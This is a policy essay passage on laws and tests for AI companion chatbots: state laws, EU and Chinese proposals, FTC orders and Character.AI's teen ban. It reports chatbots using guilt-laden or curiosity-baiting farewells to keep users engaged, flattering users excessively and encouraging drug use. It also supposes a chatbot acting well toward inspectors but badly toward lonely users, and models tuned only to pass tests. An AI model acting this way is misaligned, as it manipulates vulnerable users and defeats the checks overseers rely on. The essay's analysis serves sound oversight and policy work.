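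Averages would still hide serious harm to a few people, so the company should report separately on those most at risk. It should choose them by how they behaved before the test. A more gripping version creates new heavy users, so comparing the heaviest users of each version during the test would mean comparing different kinds of people. In a test with a million people per version, the 1% who had used the AI most beforehand would be 10,000 people per version. If 500 of them replied in each group, the company could reliably detect a difference in well-being of about 0.18 standard deviations.

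The company could try several definitions of "most at risk" and publish only the one with the best result, unless it had to define the group in advance. Identifying these users would also reduce their privacy. A company could use a list of lonely or dependent users to protect them, but it could also use the list to sell to them, as game companies do with their lists of high spenders.

### Tests before release

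Tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance are cheaper because they need no real users. A company writes a set of conversations, has the chatbot reply, and scores the replies before release. It can run thousands of these in an afternoon. OpenAI now runs both kinds of test.

These tests are also the easiest to game, even by accident. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, they may fix only the kinds of conversation in the test. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot did as well as the original model on standard tests but encouraged 2% of its simulated users to take drugs. A better test would include users who seem gullible, lonely or eager for praise, and would use conversations written by outsiders that the developers hadn't seen. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would require independent testing before release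 for any chatbot that minors can be expected to use. The added cost and delay would affect small companies more than large ones.

These measures are all voluntary. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that governments should have the power to recall harmful products, and that no company offering AI companions can act safely alone because it would lose users to rivals that compete for engagement. The second claim is too strong as a general claim, since the wellness app Flourish manages without manipulative farewells. But a company that gave up the most effective manipulative farewell might well lose engagement to a rival that kept it.

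### Three American state laws

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026 and mostly requires warnings. Companies must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and they must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) are stricter and take effect on 1 January 2027.

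| | California | Washington | Oregon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the rules for minors cover | Users the company knows are minors | Known minors, and users of chatbots aimed at minors | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors |
| Reminders for minors | Every three hours, that it is an AI and to take a break | Every hour, that it is an AI | Every three hours, that it is an AI and to take a break |
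| Limits on engagement techniques for minors | None | Eight listed techniques | Rewards meant to prolong use; guilt when a user tries to leave |
| Minimum damages in a private lawsuit | $1,000 per violation | None set | $1,000 per violation |

Washington requires "reasonable measures" against what it calls manipulative engagement techniques. These include "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", prompting a minor to come back for companionship, simulating loneliness or guilt when the minor tries to leave, and asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Oregon's law covers fewer techniques. It bars AI companions from responding to a minor's goodbye with unsolicited messages of "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment", or from otherwise trying to make the minor feel guilty.

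These rules closely match the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues collected, except for the most effective one, which hinted at something the user would miss. It relies on curiosity rather than guilt, so Oregon's rule on goodbyes probably doesn't cover it. Washington also bars statements designed to discourage breaks, and that ban might cover it, but a company could argue that "one more thing" is ordinary conversation.

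Both laws also deal better with engagement than with approval. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings can end up with one that flatters teenagers, even if nobody designed the praise to prolong use. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o praised people excessively, but OpenAI could have truthfully said it was trying to make a more helpful model.

California's and Washington's AI companion laws could also cover general chatbots and tutors, according to *The Rest of the West*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Both laws define a companion by what it can do, including sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Oregon's narrower definition requires a system to remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue. All three laws exempt game characters that talk only about the game.

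### A rule taken from slot machines

One proposed rule drew directly on research on gambling. California's bill originally required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving any user rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", which is a fair description of a variable schedule. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the July version, gave the example of an unprompted "I miss you" to a user who had gone quiet.

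The rule was still in the bill when the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243* (2025) summarised it on 20 August. By the 4 September version, legislators had removed the rule and a requirement for outside audits. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the final text, *SB 243* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had objected that the rule restricted speech and that chatbot addiction wasn't clearly serious enough to justify limiting what adults can experience.

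Oregon requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from giving minors rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", with the purpose of reinforcing behaviour or maximising the time they spend with it. The first draft, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546*, banned this outright. The Washington State Legislature's original bill, *House Bill 2225* (2026), listed three techniques and the final law lists eight, but none concerns unpredictable rewards.

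California's wording would have been hard to apply to a chatbot. A loot box has a price, a prize and odds, so it is easy to tell when a player gets a reward. In a conversation, any funny or kind reply might count as a reward, and friends also give such replies unpredictably. A chatbot that said "I miss you" at six every evening would be predictable but just as manipulative. Oregon's "or otherwise" avoids this problem by making the company's purpose matter more than the timing of rewards, but someone then has to prove that purpose. Records of a training run like Chai's, which rewarded replies that kept people talking, would be good evidence, but most companies don't publish them.

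### Europe's proposals on dependence and memory

The EU had no law specific to AI companions when Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reviewed the subject for the European Parliament in May. Its AI Act bans some manipulative systems, but the ban requires "significant harm", a threshold that often excludes psychological harm, according to BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026).

In September the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act. Article 14 covers both AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Companies would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" and assess the risks before release. All but small companies would also have to keep monitoring those risks afterwards. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor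 had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety required it.

The proposal doesn't define when attachment becomes dependence. In the British trial, about one more adult in every 23 showed signs of dependence with a warm chatbot than with a cold one. A regulator could say that a product with that effect and a million users is likely to create dependence, while a company could reply that 22 out of 23 people were unaffected.

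The memory rule is much clearer, but it has drawbacks. A chatbot with no record of yesterday's conversation can't pick up a homework project where the student left off. It may also miss that she mentioned suicide the night before, which is why the exception for safety matters. We also don't know how much dependence the rule would prevent. The sycophantic chatbot that left adults less satisfied with other people after three weeks had no memory of earlier conversations.

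Roeingh objects that Article 14 doesn't expressly mention how companies train their models, although training can produce the agreeable, humanlike manner that people become attached to. This is a real gap, but the article may still cover training indirectly, because a company whose model's manner is likely to create dependence would have to change that manner somehow, and retraining is one way to do it. The bigger difficulty is that an inspector who looked only at features such as memory and notifications could miss the problem.

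The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also cover chatbots used by adults, since the features it would let people switch off include certain interactions with AI. But a chatbot's manner isn't a separate feature like a streak or a notification. A switch for it is technically possible, since the researchers in the British trial could adjust one model's warmth, but the act would have to state clearly that companies must offer this switch.

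### China, the FTC and Character.AI

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. Companies would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. Larger services would also need a security assessment. The draft would prohibit companies from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Like Oregon's rule on rewards, this ban depends on the company's aim, so it could in principle apply to the choice of training signal.

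An outsider can't see a company's design goals by talking to its chatbot, just as players couldn't see that Nexon had lowered its odds. So enforcing a rule about those goals requires a regulator with access to internal records.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the company behind Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. If the answers include A/B tests, they could show which features raise engagement and whether anyone checked those features for other effects.

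Character.AI went further than any of these rules. In October 2025, facing lawsuits from families, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. It also introduced age checks and offered teenagers other features, such as making videos and stories.

A ban on open-ended chat is simple to define, but teenagers can lie about their age or switch to another app, much as South Korean children got around the night-time ban on online games. Teenagers who leave Character.AI may be worse off if they move to a less careful companion app, and may notice little difference if they have the same conversations with a general chatbot.

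### Which rules could an outsider check?

Game companies mostly followed the rules that were easy to check and enforce. Rules for AI vary widely in how easy they are to check.

| Rule | Is it clearly defined? | Can outsiders test it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular reminders (all three states) | Yes | Yes, by keeping a conversation open |
| No guilt when a minor leaves (Washington, Oregon) | Mostly | Yes, by sending many goodbyes |
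| No memory of a minor's earlier chats by default (KIDS Act) | Yes | Mostly, by mentioning something and asking about it later |
| No open-ended chat for minors (Character.AI) | Yes | Partly, since nobody can easily count children posing as adults |
| No excessive praise meant to prolong use (Washington) | No | Only the praise, not what it is for |
| No rewards meant to prolong use (Oregon) | Partly | Not without company records |
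| No features likely to create dependence (KIDS Act) | No | Only with long studies |
| No addictive design goals (Chinese draft) | Partly | Not without company records |

The easiest rules to check are not necessarily the most useful. A reminder every three hours that a companion is an AI does nothing for a teenager who talks to it for 40 minutes every night and probably knows this already.

Even a simple test can miss bad behaviour. If a companion chatbot tries to make users feel guilty in 1% of goodbyes, an inspector who says goodbye 200 times has about a 13% chance of never seeing this. The chatbot could also behave well with the inspector and badly with users who seem lonely, so she would need test accounts with different personalities and some chat history.

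Enforcement may be stronger than it was for Belgium's loot box ban, which depended on a regulator with few staff. In California and Oregon, anyone injured by a violation can sue. If a companion sent one guilt-inducing message to each of 10,000 minors in Oregon, the company could owe $10 million, but only if each minor found out about the law, sued and showed that the message had injured them. California's law gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users are, because most of its protections for minors apply only when the company knows a user is a minor. In Oregon, "reason to believe" that a user is a minor is enough, so not knowing is a weaker defence.

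### The case against strict rules

Some critics think lawmakers are moving too fast. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, reports that US states had nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026. ITIF objects to vague definitions of harm, the idea of online addiction, and age checks, which at least inconvenience adults. Checks that require identity documents also make people less anonymous when they discuss private things.

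Strict rules could also take away something useful. Companions relieve loneliness for a while, and the trials found no measurable harm to the average adult's mental health over a few weeks. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a French survey in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. The group was fairly small, and the figure is worrying if the chatbot replaces a parent. But some of those children may have nobody else they trust, and a company that fears lawsuits might make its chatbot change the subject whenever a child is upset.

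Age limits also raise a question about autonomy. Writers at the Uehiro Oxford Institute criticise a British proposal under which a 17-year-old could legally have sex with another person but not act out a romance with a chatbot. They see no conclusive evidence that the chatbot is riskier. The comparison is fair, but the chatbot, unlike a human partner, is a product that a company has tuned on millions of users.

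Adults have a stronger claim to choose for themselves. Someone who wants a jealous companion, and still wants one after thinking about it, isn't obviously making a mistake. But the same respect for choice supports some restrictions. A user who says goodbye has said she wants to leave, and a rule that makes the companion accept this takes away nothing she asked for. Rules on farewells, easy cancellation and working off switches are therefore much easier to defend for adults than bans on romance or warmth.

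Virginia's technology commission, JCOTS, reached a similar view after studying two chatbot bills. Its *Supplementary Report* (2026) favours regulating design features over content, giving users choices, and reviewing laws after they take effect. Governments largely didn't review their rules on games, so nobody knows whether most of those rules left players better off.

Washington and Oregon could provide better evidence, but only if researchers survey teenagers there and in states without such laws before the rules take effect in January, less than four weeks from now. Even then, if companies change their chatbots nationwide, a comparison between states would show no difference, however much the laws had helped.
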